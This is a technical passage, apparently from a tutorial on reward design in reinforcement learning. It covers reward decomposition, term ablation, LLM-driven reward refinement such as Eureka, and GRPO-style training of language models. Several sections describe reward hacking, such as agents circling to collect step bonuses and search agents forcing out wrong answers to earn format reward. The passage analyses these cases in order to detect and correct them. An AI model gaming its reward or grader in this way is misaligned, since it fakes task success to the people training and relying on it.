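| Total | −19 | −25 | +6 |

A table with many terms is hard to read, so they also define a *minimal sufficient explanation*. It first lists the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages total 7, and speed and position together give 11, so the crash term isn't needed. The explanation then lists the smallest set of disadvantages that makes each of those advantages necessary. Without position, only 6 points of advantage would remain. Angle and fuel together total 7, which is more than 6, so both are included.

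These explanations are closely related to influence, because for a tiny change in a continuous action, a term's reward difference is approximately its gradient multiplied by the change. Influence is easier to average over many states, but a reward difference also shows which of two actions each term favours.

Reward decomposition has become the standard way to explain actions by their expected reward. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, covers research up to 2024 and finds that eight of the ten such methods use it. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining reinforcement learning to mere mortals*, tested bar charts of each term's expected reward on people without expertise in the field.

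*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reports two larger tests with participants recruited online. After screening, 127 people judged agents driving on a simulated highway, and 159 judged agents playing Pacman. They had to work out each agent's priorities, such as whether it put more weight on speed or on changing lanes. Some saw short videos, and others saw still images with bars showing how much reward the agent expected from each term.

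The bars improved people's answers in both studies. The benefit was clear even for a driving agent that earned fairly similar rewards for speeding up (8 points) and changing lanes (5 points). With videos, participants judged this agent correctly 18% or 26% of the time, depending on how the researchers selected the scenes. With bars, the figures were 44% and 55%. But people who saw the bars were no more confident or satisfied than people who saw videos of the most important moments, so a designer shouldn't judge such a tool by how helpful it feels.

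The study by Septon and colleagues is good evidence that people can read these bar charts, but weaker evidence that the charts correctly explain what an agent does. They trained their agents with HRA, whose forecasts can describe several incompatible policies at once. In Pacman, they also used the agents' Q-values to help decide which answers were correct.

Knowing which term drove a choice isn't enough for the designer to know what to change, either. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) argues that reward-based explanations need further steps before people can act on them, and suggests tracing each term's forecast to the training experiences that shaped it. In Lunar Lander, for example, the flat landing forecast became useful only after someone checked what the simulator did after touchdown.

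### Removing a term and retraining

The most direct way to find out whether a term matters is to remove it, train again and compare the results. The comparison should use the task score, because removing the term changes the total return even if the behaviour stays the same. Each version of the reward also needs several seeds.

Measuring influence and retraining without a term can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the term matters. Suppose two terms both have the forecast −(a − 1)². Each has half of the influence at a = 0, but the best action is 1 with either or both of them, so removing one would not change it, though learning might be slower. A survival bonus may have almost no influence on a robot that walks well, but without it the robot might never have learned to stand. This could be visible in the influence curve from early in training, but not in the final policy's influence.

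Retraining without a large reward term changes the overall size of the reward, so the learning algorithm's settings may no longer suit it. In SAC, for example, smaller rewards make the bonus for randomness relatively more important, unless the algorithm adjusts the bonus's weight. A drop in the task score might then have little to do with what the term rewarded.

Retraining without each term also takes a lot of compute. With eight terms and five seeds, a designer needs 40 runs that each leave out one term, plus five with the full reward. Going by the speeds that MacGlashan and colleagues measured, five runs of SAC-D would take about as long as six ordinary runs, but with CAGrad they would take as long as 33. The saving therefore depends heavily on whether the task needs CAGrad. A sensible compromise is to use influence to choose two or three suspicious terms and retrain without each of those.

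*TREX* (2026) applies a similar method to the experience an agent learns from. It groups recorded behaviour into clusters, retrains with one cluster left out, and measures the relative change in the return for each objective,

ΔRᵢ = (Rᵢ,full − Rᵢ,without) / Rᵢ,full.

The same formula works for removing a reward term if the task score replaces the return. If a robot covers 100 metres with the full reward and 80 with one term removed, the result is 0.2. The ratio is unreliable when the original score is close to zero, so the difference between the two scores is a better measure for a policy that barely succeeds.

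An alternative that takes less computation is to leave a term out only when the trained agent chooses its actions. *Strategy Masking* (2025) does this by multiplying each term's forecast by an adjustable number, which can be zero. According to the paper, this differs from training without the term. For example, a robot may have learned to walk slowly to save energy. If the designer multiplies the energy forecast by zero, the progress forecast is still based on the robot walking slowly after the next action, even though a robot trained without the energy penalty might have learned to run.

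### When the forecasts mislead

The same problem affects every use of value decomposition. The forecasts describe the current policy, so adding them up with new weights gives the current policy's return under the new reward. This sum does not predict what the agent will do after further training.

The forecasts can also be wrong, and a simple test is to look for impossible values. Juozapaitis and colleagues found large positive forecasts for terms that can only be penalties, and traced them to small errors that the optimiser introduced early in training and that later updates amplified. MacGlashan and colleagues also saw the crash forecast drift above zero, especially when the agent learned from a small store of past experience. They capped the training target at zero, which made the forecasts easier to interpret but didn't change how well the agent learned.

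Errors in the forecasts of different reward terms are harder to notice when they cancel. If one forecast is 5 too high and another is 5 too low, the total is exactly right and the policy may do well, but the explanation of its choices is wrong. The explained variance is therefore worth calculating separately for each term. This still doesn't fully validate a term's measured influence, which depends on how its forecast changes with the action. A forecast can be accurate for the actions the policy usually takes and still have the wrong slope with respect to the action.

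A Q-function's slopes can be wrong because the network has picked up an accidental correlation, for example between the movement of a gripper and a reward that depends only on the wheels. An influence calculation would count this as a real effect. *SLAC* (2025), a method for training real robots, addresses this by learning a separate Q-function for each reward term and hiding from it any part of the action that can't affect that term. This requires knowing which parts of the action affect which terms. If a relevant part is hidden by mistake, the calculation will miss a real effect.

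According to *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2026), which uses separate forecasts for the task and the grasp, forecasting each reward term separately helps most when the main difficulty is forecasting reward, and less when it is extracting useful features from the observations. Separate forecasts also rely on each term depending on only a few state variables, with little overlap between terms.

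Another recent extension, from *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025), splits each forecast by future time step. This would distinguish between two terms that both have a forecast of 5 when one delivers its reward on the next step and the other over the next hundred. These newer methods extend the separate forecasts, but they do not replace influence as a measure of what drives a decision.

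The derivation also needs the reward to be a weighted sum. Each term can be as complicated as the designer likes, but if the reward is speed multiplied by balance, the designer has to treat the product as one term, because separate forecasts of speed and balance can't be combined to forecast it. When the code returns only a total, *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite the reward function so that it returns its terms separately. The designer can easily check on recorded steps that the new terms add up to the old reward, but this doesn't show that the terms' names describe them correctly.

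Finally, calculating influence requires a Q-function, but PPO normally learns only a value function. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* adapts PPO to learn a separate value function for each reward term and uses these to calculate each term's *advantage*, an estimate of how much better or worse the term turned out after an action than predicted from that state. If a robot never falls, the advantage of its survival bonus should be close to zero, however large the bonus is. A designer could compare how much the weighted advantages vary to get a rough idea of which terms drive the updates. But advantages cover only actions the robot took, and they include luck, so it takes many samples to separate a term's effect from noise.

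## Revising the reward from training statistics

Once a designer has traced a problem to a particular reward term, the next step is to edit the reward and train again. A few kinds of edit cover most cases:

| Diagnosis | Edit | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A term outweighs the others and pulls the policy away from the task | Lower its weight | Whether the policy now ignores the term |
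| The physical quantity changes but the term hardly responds | Change the formula | Whether the term now saturates somewhere else |
| The agent collects a bonus far more often than the task requires | Give the bonus once per episode | Whether the agent goes on to the next stage |
| The agent earns a bonus for speed or style without doing the task | Give the bonus only if the episode succeeds | Whether the agent succeeds often enough to learn from it |
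| The term has little influence at any stage of training | Drop it | Whether the task score holds up over several seeds |

Halving a term's weight makes the term half as steep everywhere, while changing a constant inside its formula can move the range in which the term responds. For example, the robot-hand term exp(−10d), where d is a distance in metres, has a slope of only 0.07 at half a metre and 3.7 at 10 centimetres. With exp(−2d), the slopes are 0.74 and 1.6, so the hand gets a much stronger signal far from the object but a weaker one close to it.

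A one-time bonus prevents the agent from earning reward by repetition. In the circling example, the agent earned 0.12 for every forward step. If it earned this only on its first visit to each square, the 36 squares inside the grid's outer wall would limit the total to 4.32.

Alternatively, the program could save up the forward bonus and give it only when the agent reaches the goal. Going straight there in 50 steps would then have a discounted return of (10 + 6) × 0.99⁴⁹ = 9.78. Circling for 100 steps first would give (10 + 18) × 0.99¹⁴⁹ = 6.26, so the detour would no longer increase the return. However, the bonus doesn't help an agent that has never reached the goal. This edit therefore works better for terms that describe how well the agent does the task than for terms that help it find the solution.

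### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose one edit raises the success rate by 15 points and another lowers it by 10. If the designer makes both at once, success rises by 5 points and the harmful edit stays in the reward. Testing each edit separately, with the same seeds and training settings, would show which one lowers the success rate.

Testing reward edits one at a time can miss edits that only work together. For example, an agent may need one bonus for finding the key and another for opening the door, and adding either alone may leave the success rate at zero. The designer can train four versions of the reward: the original, one with each edit, and one with both. With five seeds each, this takes 20 runs. If the success rate is zero for all four versions, intermediate measurements, such as how often the agent picks up the key, can still show whether an edit helped.

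### Eureka

Eureka, which earlier sections have drawn on for its reward terms and its advice, automates the whole cycle of writing, testing and revising. Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines the robot's observations. The search then works as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently.
2. The program trains one policy with each and measures its task score.
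3. It selects the reward with the highest task score in that round and lists how each reward term, the task score and the episode length changed during training. Ma and colleagues call this summary *reward reflection*.
4. GPT-4 receives the selected reward and its summary, and writes 16 new versions.

One search has five rounds of 16 versions each, or 80 training runs, and returns the best reward from any round. Ma and colleagues ran five searches, or 400 training runs, for each task. Writing 16 versions at a time also protects against faulty code. If each version had an even chance of failing to run, all 16 would fail in only about one round in 65,000.

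The prompt contains the earlier advice on flat terms, oversized terms and near-zero success, and an instruction to go through the terms one by one before writing code. GPT-4 receives only the latest selected reward and its record, so it can't learn from edits that failed in earlier rounds.

In one example from the paper's appendix, a simulated humanoid had to run as fast as possible. The reward was exp(v) + exp(h), where v is forward speed and h is the height of the torso. GPT-4 received this record, along with the values at the checkpoints in between:

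| | First value | Last value | Minimum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed term | 1.05 | 204.21 | 1.05 | 116.81 | 235.50 |
| Posture term | 3.26 | 3.27 | 3.02 | 3.27 | 3.33 |
| Task score | −0.05 | 3.67 | −0.05 | 2.95 | 3.79 |
| Episode length | 31.94 | 136.41 | 25.89 | 120.44 | 142.11 |

GPT-4 concluded that the posture term had little effect because its values were nearly identical throughout. It changed the speed term to exp(v/5) and the posture term to exp(h/10), and added a penalty for large actions. The best reward in the next round scored 4.37, up from 3.79.

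The new formulas made the two terms more equal. The old speed term's last value, 204, corresponds to a speed of about 5.3, at which the new term is 2.9. The posture term falls from 3.27 to about 1.13, so the speed term goes from 62 times the posture term to less than 3 times. But the posture term also became much less sensitive to height. A 10-centimetre drop used to reduce it by about 0.31 and now reduces it by about 0.01.

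GPT-4 may also have misdiagnosed the posture term, which might have been flat because the robot's torso was already at a good height. Because GPT-4 changed three things at once, the higher score doesn't show which change helped. Each score comes from the best checkpoint of a single training run, which the program selected from up to 16 runs, so chance may account for some of the gain.

Overall, Eureka's rewards outperformed human-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. As described earlier, Ma and colleagues averaged each run's best checkpoint for these final results. To compare tasks with different units, they calculated a normalised score,

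(method − sparse) / |human − sparse|,

where "sparse" is the result of training on the task score alone and "human" is the result of training on the human-written reward. A score of 1 therefore matches the human-written reward.

The search can also start from a human-written reward. In a task where two robot hands pour from a kettle into a bucket, one round of revision raised the success rate from 11% with the human-written reward to 91%. On the tasks Ma and colleagues tried, starting from the human-written reward gave better results than either using that reward unchanged or searching from scratch.

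### Refinement with automatic warnings

Eureka relies on GPT-4 to diagnose failures from training statistics. Wang and colleagues added a program that checks for specific failures and describes them to the language model in words. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write a reward function, trained an agent on it for 500 episodes, and then gave the model its previous code, the success rate, the mean total reward and any warnings from the program.

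Their program has three rules:

- The hacking alarm described earlier goes off if the mean reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%.
- If the mean reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%, it warns that the shaping is too weak.
- If the success rate is between 10% and 70% and has improved by less than 5 points, it warns of a plateau. This rule applies only after more than 1,000 episodes, so it could never take effect in the 500-episode runs.

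The rules use only the total reward and the success rate. They can suggest that something is wrong, but the language model has to infer from the code which reward term is responsible.

The model could revise the reward up to three times and stopped early if success reached 95%. Wang and colleagues then trained a new agent for 3,000 episodes and measured success over the last 100. They repeated the process with ten seeds, each with its own reward function.

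One of the most damaging faults they found was *reward flooding*, in which small rewards for every step add up to more than the reward for finishing. The agent that walked in circles is one example. In another run on the same 8×8 DoorKey grid, the first reward function gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. With γ = 0.99, holding the key indefinitely earns a discounted total of almost 1, about four times the bonus for opening the door. The agent trained on this reward reached 29% success in a short training run.

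The first revision removed the holding bonus and rewarded the agent for getting further to the right than before, which raised success to 67%. The second increased the key and door bonuses to 0.5 and added bonuses for exploring, and success rose to 78%. The last revision removed the exploration bonuses and penalised the agent for standing still for more than 60 steps. An agent trained on this version for the full 3,000 episodes reached 99%, though the longer training may explain some of the last increase.

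The average success rates over all ten seeds varied a lot between tasks:

| Task | No shaping | One attempt by the model | After refinement | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

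The largest gains were on DoorKey and KeyCorridor, where the agent must find a key and reach an object behind a locked door. On LavaGap and FourRooms, the refined rewards were better than the first attempts but worse than no shaping. The KeyCorridor results varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 28.5 points.

Refinement used up to 1,500 extra training episodes. Wang and colleagues also trained agents with unrefined rewards for the same total of 4,500 episodes. On DoorKey, these agents' success rate stayed at about 58%, so extra training doesn't explain the gain from refinement. On KeyCorridor, their success rate rose from 31.2% after 3,000 episodes to 54.8% after 4,500, so extra training may explain a good part of the apparent benefit.

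### How much the warnings contributed

The refinement prompts contained general advice that the first prompts did not, such as to avoid rewards for every step and to remember that action 0 turns the agent left and action 2 moves it forward. To separate this advice from the warnings, Wang and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback:

| Feedback to the language model | DoorKey 8×8 | KeyCorridor |
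|---|---|---|
| Numbers, general advice and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Numbers and general advice | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% |

On KeyCorridor, general advice accounts for 59 of the 75 points between the worst and best conditions. The warnings may account for the other 16, but the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from −14 to 47. On DoorKey, one seed reached 1% without warnings and 100% with them, which accounts for 9.9 points of the 10-point average gap.

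Wang and colleagues also removed the rules one at a time and ran each version with three seeds. Without the hacking rule, success rose from 71% to 100% on KeyCorridor and from 93% to 95% on DoorKey. They suspect that the rule had wrongly flagged rewards that were working, which led the model to rewrite them. Without the weak-shaping rule, success on DoorKey fell from 93% to 64%.

These differences are hard to interpret because success on KeyCorridor fell from 71% to 18% without the plateau rule, even though that rule never took effect. This drop can only come from chance differences in the rewards the model wrote and in the training runs, so the smaller changes attributed to the other rules could have the same cause.

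Changing the thresholds produced similarly mixed results. As the reward threshold for the hacking rule increased from 0.3 to 0.5 to 1.0, success on DoorKey rose from 80% to 94% to 99%, but success on KeyCorridor fell from 74% to 53% to 48%. The length of the short training runs seemed to matter too. With 300, 500 and 800 episodes, success was 67%, 100% and 98% on DoorKey, and 49%, 40% and 100% on KeyCorridor. Each of these tests used at most five seeds.

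Another experiment casts doubt on the KeyCorridor result. Wang and colleagues tested whether it helped to give the reward function written descriptions of events, such as "opened door". They repeated the standard procedure, which includes these descriptions, with five seeds. Success was 55.2%, far below the original 86.7%. Without the descriptions, it was 86.8%. The descriptions may have encouraged the model to write rewards that were too specific, but the gap between the two standard runs also suggests that ten seeds were too few for a reliable average.

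The strictest comparison gave the first attempt and the refinement the same general advice and the same complete description of the environment. Each pair also began with the same reward function and training seed. Wang and colleagues tested three language models on two tasks, with ten pairs each:

| Language model | Task | First attempt | After refinement | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
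| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey 8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 (−5.5 to 43.8) |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 (−40.3 to 30.5) |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey 8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 (−0.3 to 26.7) |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 (3.7 to 29.4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey 8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 (−0.8 to 1.3) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 (−25.1 to 51.9) |

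None of the six differences was statistically significant after correcting for six comparisons, but this doesn't prove that refinement had no effect. With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, refinement improved four of the ten pairs and left six unchanged. The test flips the signs of the differences, so with only four nonzero differences, its smallest possible p-value is 2/2⁴ = 0.125, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05 even without the correction.

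Refinement had less to fix when the first prompt was better. Haiku's first attempts on DoorKey succeeded 79.2% of the time with the complete description and 58.3% with the basic prompt. None of the rewards in this comparison used a wrong action number or an undocumented variable, although Wang and colleagues had often seen such errors with the basic prompt. A designer who uses a language model should therefore describe the environment fully before building a system to correct the model's mistakes.

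### When the warnings don't fit the task

Wang and colleagues also tried refinement on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and on Hopper. Neither task has a definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero even for an agent that ran well. The mean reward was about 2,000, far above the threshold of 0.5, so the hacking rule was triggered in every round. In response, the language model removed reward terms that had been helping.

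On Hopper, the refined rewards gave a final return of 525, while training on the simulator's standard reward for the same total number of episodes gave 882. Here the agent needed more training, and testing new rewards used up episodes that could have gone towards it.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the success-based rules with a comparison between the first and second halves of each short run. The new program gave a warning if the mean return fell by more than 10% or changed by less than 5%. This stopped the false alarms but didn't clearly improve the results. The returns were 2,215 on HalfCheetah, compared with 2,190 for a single attempt, and 472 on Hopper. A rule based only on the return also can't detect reward hacking. For a running task, it would be better to base the warning on a measure such as distance covered before falling.

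### Later systems

Later systems have changed how the search uses past rewards, what feedback the language model receives, or both. RF-Agent, by Gao and colleagues, keeps Eureka's feedback on individual reward terms but stores every reward it has tried in a tree. It usually builds on branches that have scored well, but sometimes returns to less explored ones. It then prompts the language model for a specific kind of revision, such as changing the reward's structure, adjusting only its weights, combining it with a successful reward from another branch, or trying something different. Separating structural changes from weight changes makes it easier to tell what caused an improvement.

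Gao and colleagues compared RF-Agent with Eureka on seven tasks, using GPT-4o and 80 reward functions per search. The average normalised score was 2.68 for RF-Agent and 2.00 for Eureka. Much of the difference comes from a task in which a robot arm opens a cabinet. The human-written reward succeeds only 11% of the time on this task, which makes the denominator of the normalised score very small, so RF-Agent's 79% success rate becomes a score of almost 11. Without this task, the averages are about 1.34 and 1.19.

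*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a collection of individual reward terms instead of complete functions. The language model can add, delete, modify or rewrite a term, and the program goes back to the previous collection if all the new versions perform much worse than the best so far. This addresses a weakness of Eureka, which can lose a useful term when GPT-4 rewrites the whole function.

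MLREF also uses the training record to set the weights. It calculates the correlation between each term's values and the task score during training, allowing for a delay between them. It then combines this correlation with the language model's judgement. In the circling example, the forward bonus rises in exact proportion as success falls, so the correlation is −1 and the term would lose weight. But correlation can mislead. A survival bonus may rise with success without causing it, and a penalty that prevents every collision stays at zero, so it shows no correlation with success.

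When Liu and colleagues ran all three systems with the same language model, MLREF averaged a normalised score of 3.29 on the same seven tasks, compared with 2.63 for RF-Agent and 2.14 for Eureka. The cabinet task again has a large effect. Without it, Eureka, the oldest system, is slightly ahead with an average of about 1.64, compared with 1.56 for MLREF and 1.49 for RF-Agent. Ma and colleagues had limited each task's score to 3 in their own headline average, which reduced the influence of any single task. On ten tasks with two robot hands, MLREF's average success rate was 71%, compared with 66% for Eureka and 65% for RF-Agent, although MLREF came first on only two of the tasks.

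Other systems try to reduce the number of training runs or to do without a task score. CARD, by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), uses preferences between recorded trajectories to screen a new reward before training on it. The Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process, or URDP (2025), checks how consistently a language model proposes each term and chooses the weights with a separate numerical search. With In-Context Preference Learning, or ICPL (2024), people watch videos of the trained policies and pick the best and worst, and a language model uses their choices to revise the reward. This works even when nobody can write a formula for success.

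### What the record of individual terms adds

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Ma and colleagues removed reward reflection from Eureka, so that GPT-4 received only the task score at successive checkpoints. The average normalised score on the Isaac tasks, which cover nine kinds of robot control, fell by 28.6%. The losses were larger for robots with more complicated bodies, where a reward has to combine more variables and a single score gives less information about what went wrong. Ma and colleagues averaged over repeated searches instead of taking the best one, so the comparison depends less on a lucky search.

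However, the 28.6% figure may overstate the value of the individual terms. The shorter feedback also left out episode lengths, and possibly the written advice on how to interpret the record. Wang and colleagues found that general advice alone can make a large difference. A few tasks with very high normalised scores could also have affected the average.

Wang and colleagues didn't test the value of individual terms, because none of their prompts included them. MLREF provides some indirect evidence. When Liu and colleagues let the language model choose the weights without using the correlations, performance on three tasks fell to an average of 64% of the full system's. Most of this drop came from stacking blocks, where success fell from 31% to 4%, and the full system's result on that task varied widely between seeds. When they gave the model the training record but removed the step in which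 it analyses the record, the average fell to 53%. So the record may be much more useful when the model has to explain it before editing the reward.

Ma and colleagues tested whether revising a reward works better than generating more first attempts and keeping the best. They compared 32 first attempts with two rounds of 16, and the two rounds gave better results on both sets of tasks. This supports revision, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the statistics on individual reward terms and how much from starting with a reward that already worked fairly well.

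On the grid tasks, refinement's advantage over plain resampling is less clear. Wang and colleagues generated three independent rewards, tested each for 500 episodes and kept the best, which took the same total amount of training as refinement. Refinement scored 97.6% on DoorKey, compared with 92.3% for resampling, and 86.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 60.1%. Both scored 24.3% on UnlockPickup. The differences on DoorKey and KeyCorridor could be due to chance.

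In a test of a small version of Eureka's approach, Haiku wrote two rewards and then two revisions based on training statistics alone. This reached 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, while refinement with warnings reached 94.6% and 46.5% using the same model, environment description and number of episodes. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the results give no sign that the warnings worked better than selection and simple numerical feedback.

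The evidence for recording individual terms is therefore strongest for complicated robots, and it comes mainly from one experiment. A cleaner test would remove only the values of the terms and keep the advice, the episode lengths and the number of training runs the same.

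## Applying the diagnostics to language-model training

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models to solve maths problems, write code and search the web. The language model is the policy, and each action adds one *token*, a word or part of a word, to its answer. Most of the quantities from the earlier sections have a close equivalent:

| Robot or game | Language model |
|---|---|
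| Episode | One answer, or one full run of an agent that uses tools |
| Episode length | Tokens in the answer, or turns in the agent's run |
| Time limit | Maximum answer length |
| Reward terms | Scores for correctness, format, style or brevity |
| Task score | Accuracy on held-out questions (ones kept out of training), or grades from people |

Correctness on the training questions is a reward term, so it can rise because the model has memorised answers or found a weakness in the automatic grader. The task score needs to be measured on new questions and, ideally, with a different grader.

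The program usually gives the reward once, when the answer is complete, so a model can't collect a bonus at every step as the agent that walked in circles did. It can still raise its reward by satisfying an easy term, such as the one for format, while its answers stay wrong.

### Groups that give no learning signal

Many projects use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often between 4 and 16, and the program scores each one. An answer's advantage is

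A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative advantage. PPO trains a value function to predict the reward, whereas GRPO uses the group's average reward as its prediction.

Only differences within a group matter, so a group in which every answer earns the same total teaches the model nothing. That is unavoidable when the answers are equally good, but it can also happen when they differ in ways the designer cares about. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer plus 1 for the right format, and the model writes these four answers:

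| Answer | Correct | Format | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The model learns nothing from its one correct answer. A log of the total reward would contain a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0, as if all four answers had been correct but badly formatted. A log of the separate terms would contain means of 0.25 and 0.75, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the designer could see that both terms vary but cancel each other out.

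If the designer doubles the weight on correctness, the totals become 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the advantages become 1.5 for the correct answer and −0.5 for the others. Giving the format point only to correct answers produces the same advantages, because the totals become 1, 0, 0 and 0.

### Normalising each term separately

Another approach is to compute a separate advantage for each reward term and add them up. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) do this in *GDPO* (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), then rescale the sums across the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of terms.

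GDPO still gives every answer in the four-answer example a total advantage of zero. The correctness advantages are 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and the format advantages are the same numbers with opposite signs, so they cancel. This happens with any two equally weighted terms whose total is constant, because one term rises by exactly as much as the other falls. Liu, Dong and colleagues describe a group of three answers with scores of 1, 1, 0 on one term and 0, 0, 1 on the other, and say that GDPO would give non-zero advantages. That is true of each term separately, but the two terms' advantages add up to zero for every answer.

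GDPO helps when one answer is better on several terms. If one answer fails both checks and the other passes one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. It gives the same values if the second answer passes both. Before rescaling, GDPO gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second. It also prevents a term with a wide range from outweighing the rest. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting music into computer programs, notes that high-variance terms can dominate the advantage even when the designer gives the other terms substantial weight.

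Liu, Dong and colleagues tested GDPO by training small language models to call software tools. The reward for a correct call ranged from −3 to 3, and the reward for format was 0 or 1. Over five runs, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it used the right format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter model reached 40.9% accuracy with GDPO and 39.2% with GRPO, and the difference in format was only 0.6 points. The gains are consistent but small, and the published averages have no confidence intervals.

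Normalising each reward term separately can also give too much influence to a trivial term. If four answers have style scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.51, dividing by their standard deviation gives advantages of about ±0.87, the same as for correctness scores of 0, 1, 0 and 1.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes testing four versions of a similar method on a web-search agent with five reward terms. None did better than Verma's previous reward. He blames correlations among the terms and correctness losing its larger weight. This is weak evidence against the idea, since one version was unstable, another ran out of memory, and the previous reward already had a different safeguard against reward hacking.

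### Paying for format only when the answer is correct

Lowering a reward term's weight can have little effect in GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Suppose all four answers in a group are wrong and only the first has the right format. With a format weight of 0.1, the total rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.5 for the first answer and −0.5 for the others, the same as if the first answer had been the only correct one. The weight matters only in groups where correctness also varies, and these may be a minority on hard tasks. If an agent has a 5% chance of answering each question correctly, about two-thirds of groups of eight contain no correct answer.

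This may help explain a result in *QuarkMedSearch* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Lin and colleagues used GRPO to train a 30-billion-parameter agent to answer Chinese medical questions that take many web searches, with 16 questions per training step and eight attempts at each. When they added a format score to the correctness score, the format score rose steadily while correctness oscillated without a clear upward trend. They say that to get the format reward, models trained this way learn to force out an answer, even a wrong one, before they run out of space.

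They then changed the reward to 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0.8 for a correct answer in the wrong format, and 0 for any wrong answer. With this *gated* reward, correctness rose steadily and the format score improved along with it.

The published evidence is one training curve for each reward, with no final scores. The curves show that the pattern can occur and that it disappeared in a run with the gated reward. They don't show how often either would happen, because different seeds could account for some of the contrast. On 140 held-out medical questions, reinforcement learning with the gated reward raised the agent's score from 52.2% to 55.7%, a gain of about five questions. Lin and colleagues give no matching score for the additive reward, so how much the hacking hurt performance on new questions is unknown. Their conclusion that training will always exploit the weakest signal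 is much broader than this comparison supports.

Verma provides the missing held-out scores, though for only one agent. His reward combined word overlap with the correct answer, a bonus for basing the answer on retrieved text, and penalties for cost, repeated searches and invalid tool calls. At step 500, the agent's answers exactly matched the reference on about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to about 19.9%. The agent based about 88% of its answers on retrieved text, so that part of the reward appeared to be working throughout.

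Training collapsed at step 1,302, with answers hitting the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again by step 1,416, so he blamed the reward. He then multiplied the behavioural terms by a gate that is 0 when the answer has no overlap with the reference and rises to 0.73 for a perfect match. He reports that the hacking stopped.

Gating has costs of its own:

- If no answer in a group is correct, a fully gated reward gives no signal, whereas an additive format term would at least teach the format. Lin and colleagues removed questions that were too hard or too easy, and Verma recommends training on example solutions first.
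- A gate on the whole set of behavioural terms also removes penalties from wrong answers. An agent that makes 20 useless searches and then answers wrongly pays nothing for them. Verma therefore recommends leaving penalties for unsafe actions, invalid calls and loops outside the gate.
- A wrong answer and no answer both earn 0 under Lin and colleagues' reward, so the agent still has no reason to admit that it doesn't know.

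### What the training libraries record

TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models, logs most of what a designer needs to find these problems. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, which covers version 0.22.1, the default metrics include:

- the mean and standard deviation of each reward function
- the mean and standard deviation of the weighted total
- the share of answers in groups where the total has no spread
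- the minimum, mean and maximum answer length, both for all answers and for those that finished
- the share of answers that hit the length limit
- the entropy of the model's token choices

The list has no minimum or maximum for the individual reward functions. TRL can separate the terms only if the designer supplies them as separate functions, as an example in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* does with accuracy and format. If one function adds the terms together, the log contains only their sum.

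Hugging Face interprets a group whose rewards are all equal as one where the answers are all correct or all incorrect. The four-answer example is an exception, so a high share of equal-reward groups is a reason to check the individual reward terms before replacing the questions.

The standard deviations of the separate terms can also be misleading. The training framework swift, which has many of the same metrics, calculates each term's standard deviation over all answers in the batch, according to its documentation. For the total reward, it calculates the standard deviation within each group and then averages these. Suppose a model always answers ten questions correctly and ten others incorrectly. The standard deviation of correctness over the batch is about 0.5, but correctness doesn't vary within any group, so the model can't learn from it. The designer should therefore also log each term's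 standard deviation within groups.

Here is part of a real TRL log, from the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*:

| Metric | Value |
|---|---|
| Format reward | 1.0 |
| Hint reward | 0.686 |
| Total reward | 1.686 |
| Standard deviation of total | 0.530 |
| Loss | 0.0 |
| Size of gradient | 0.098 |

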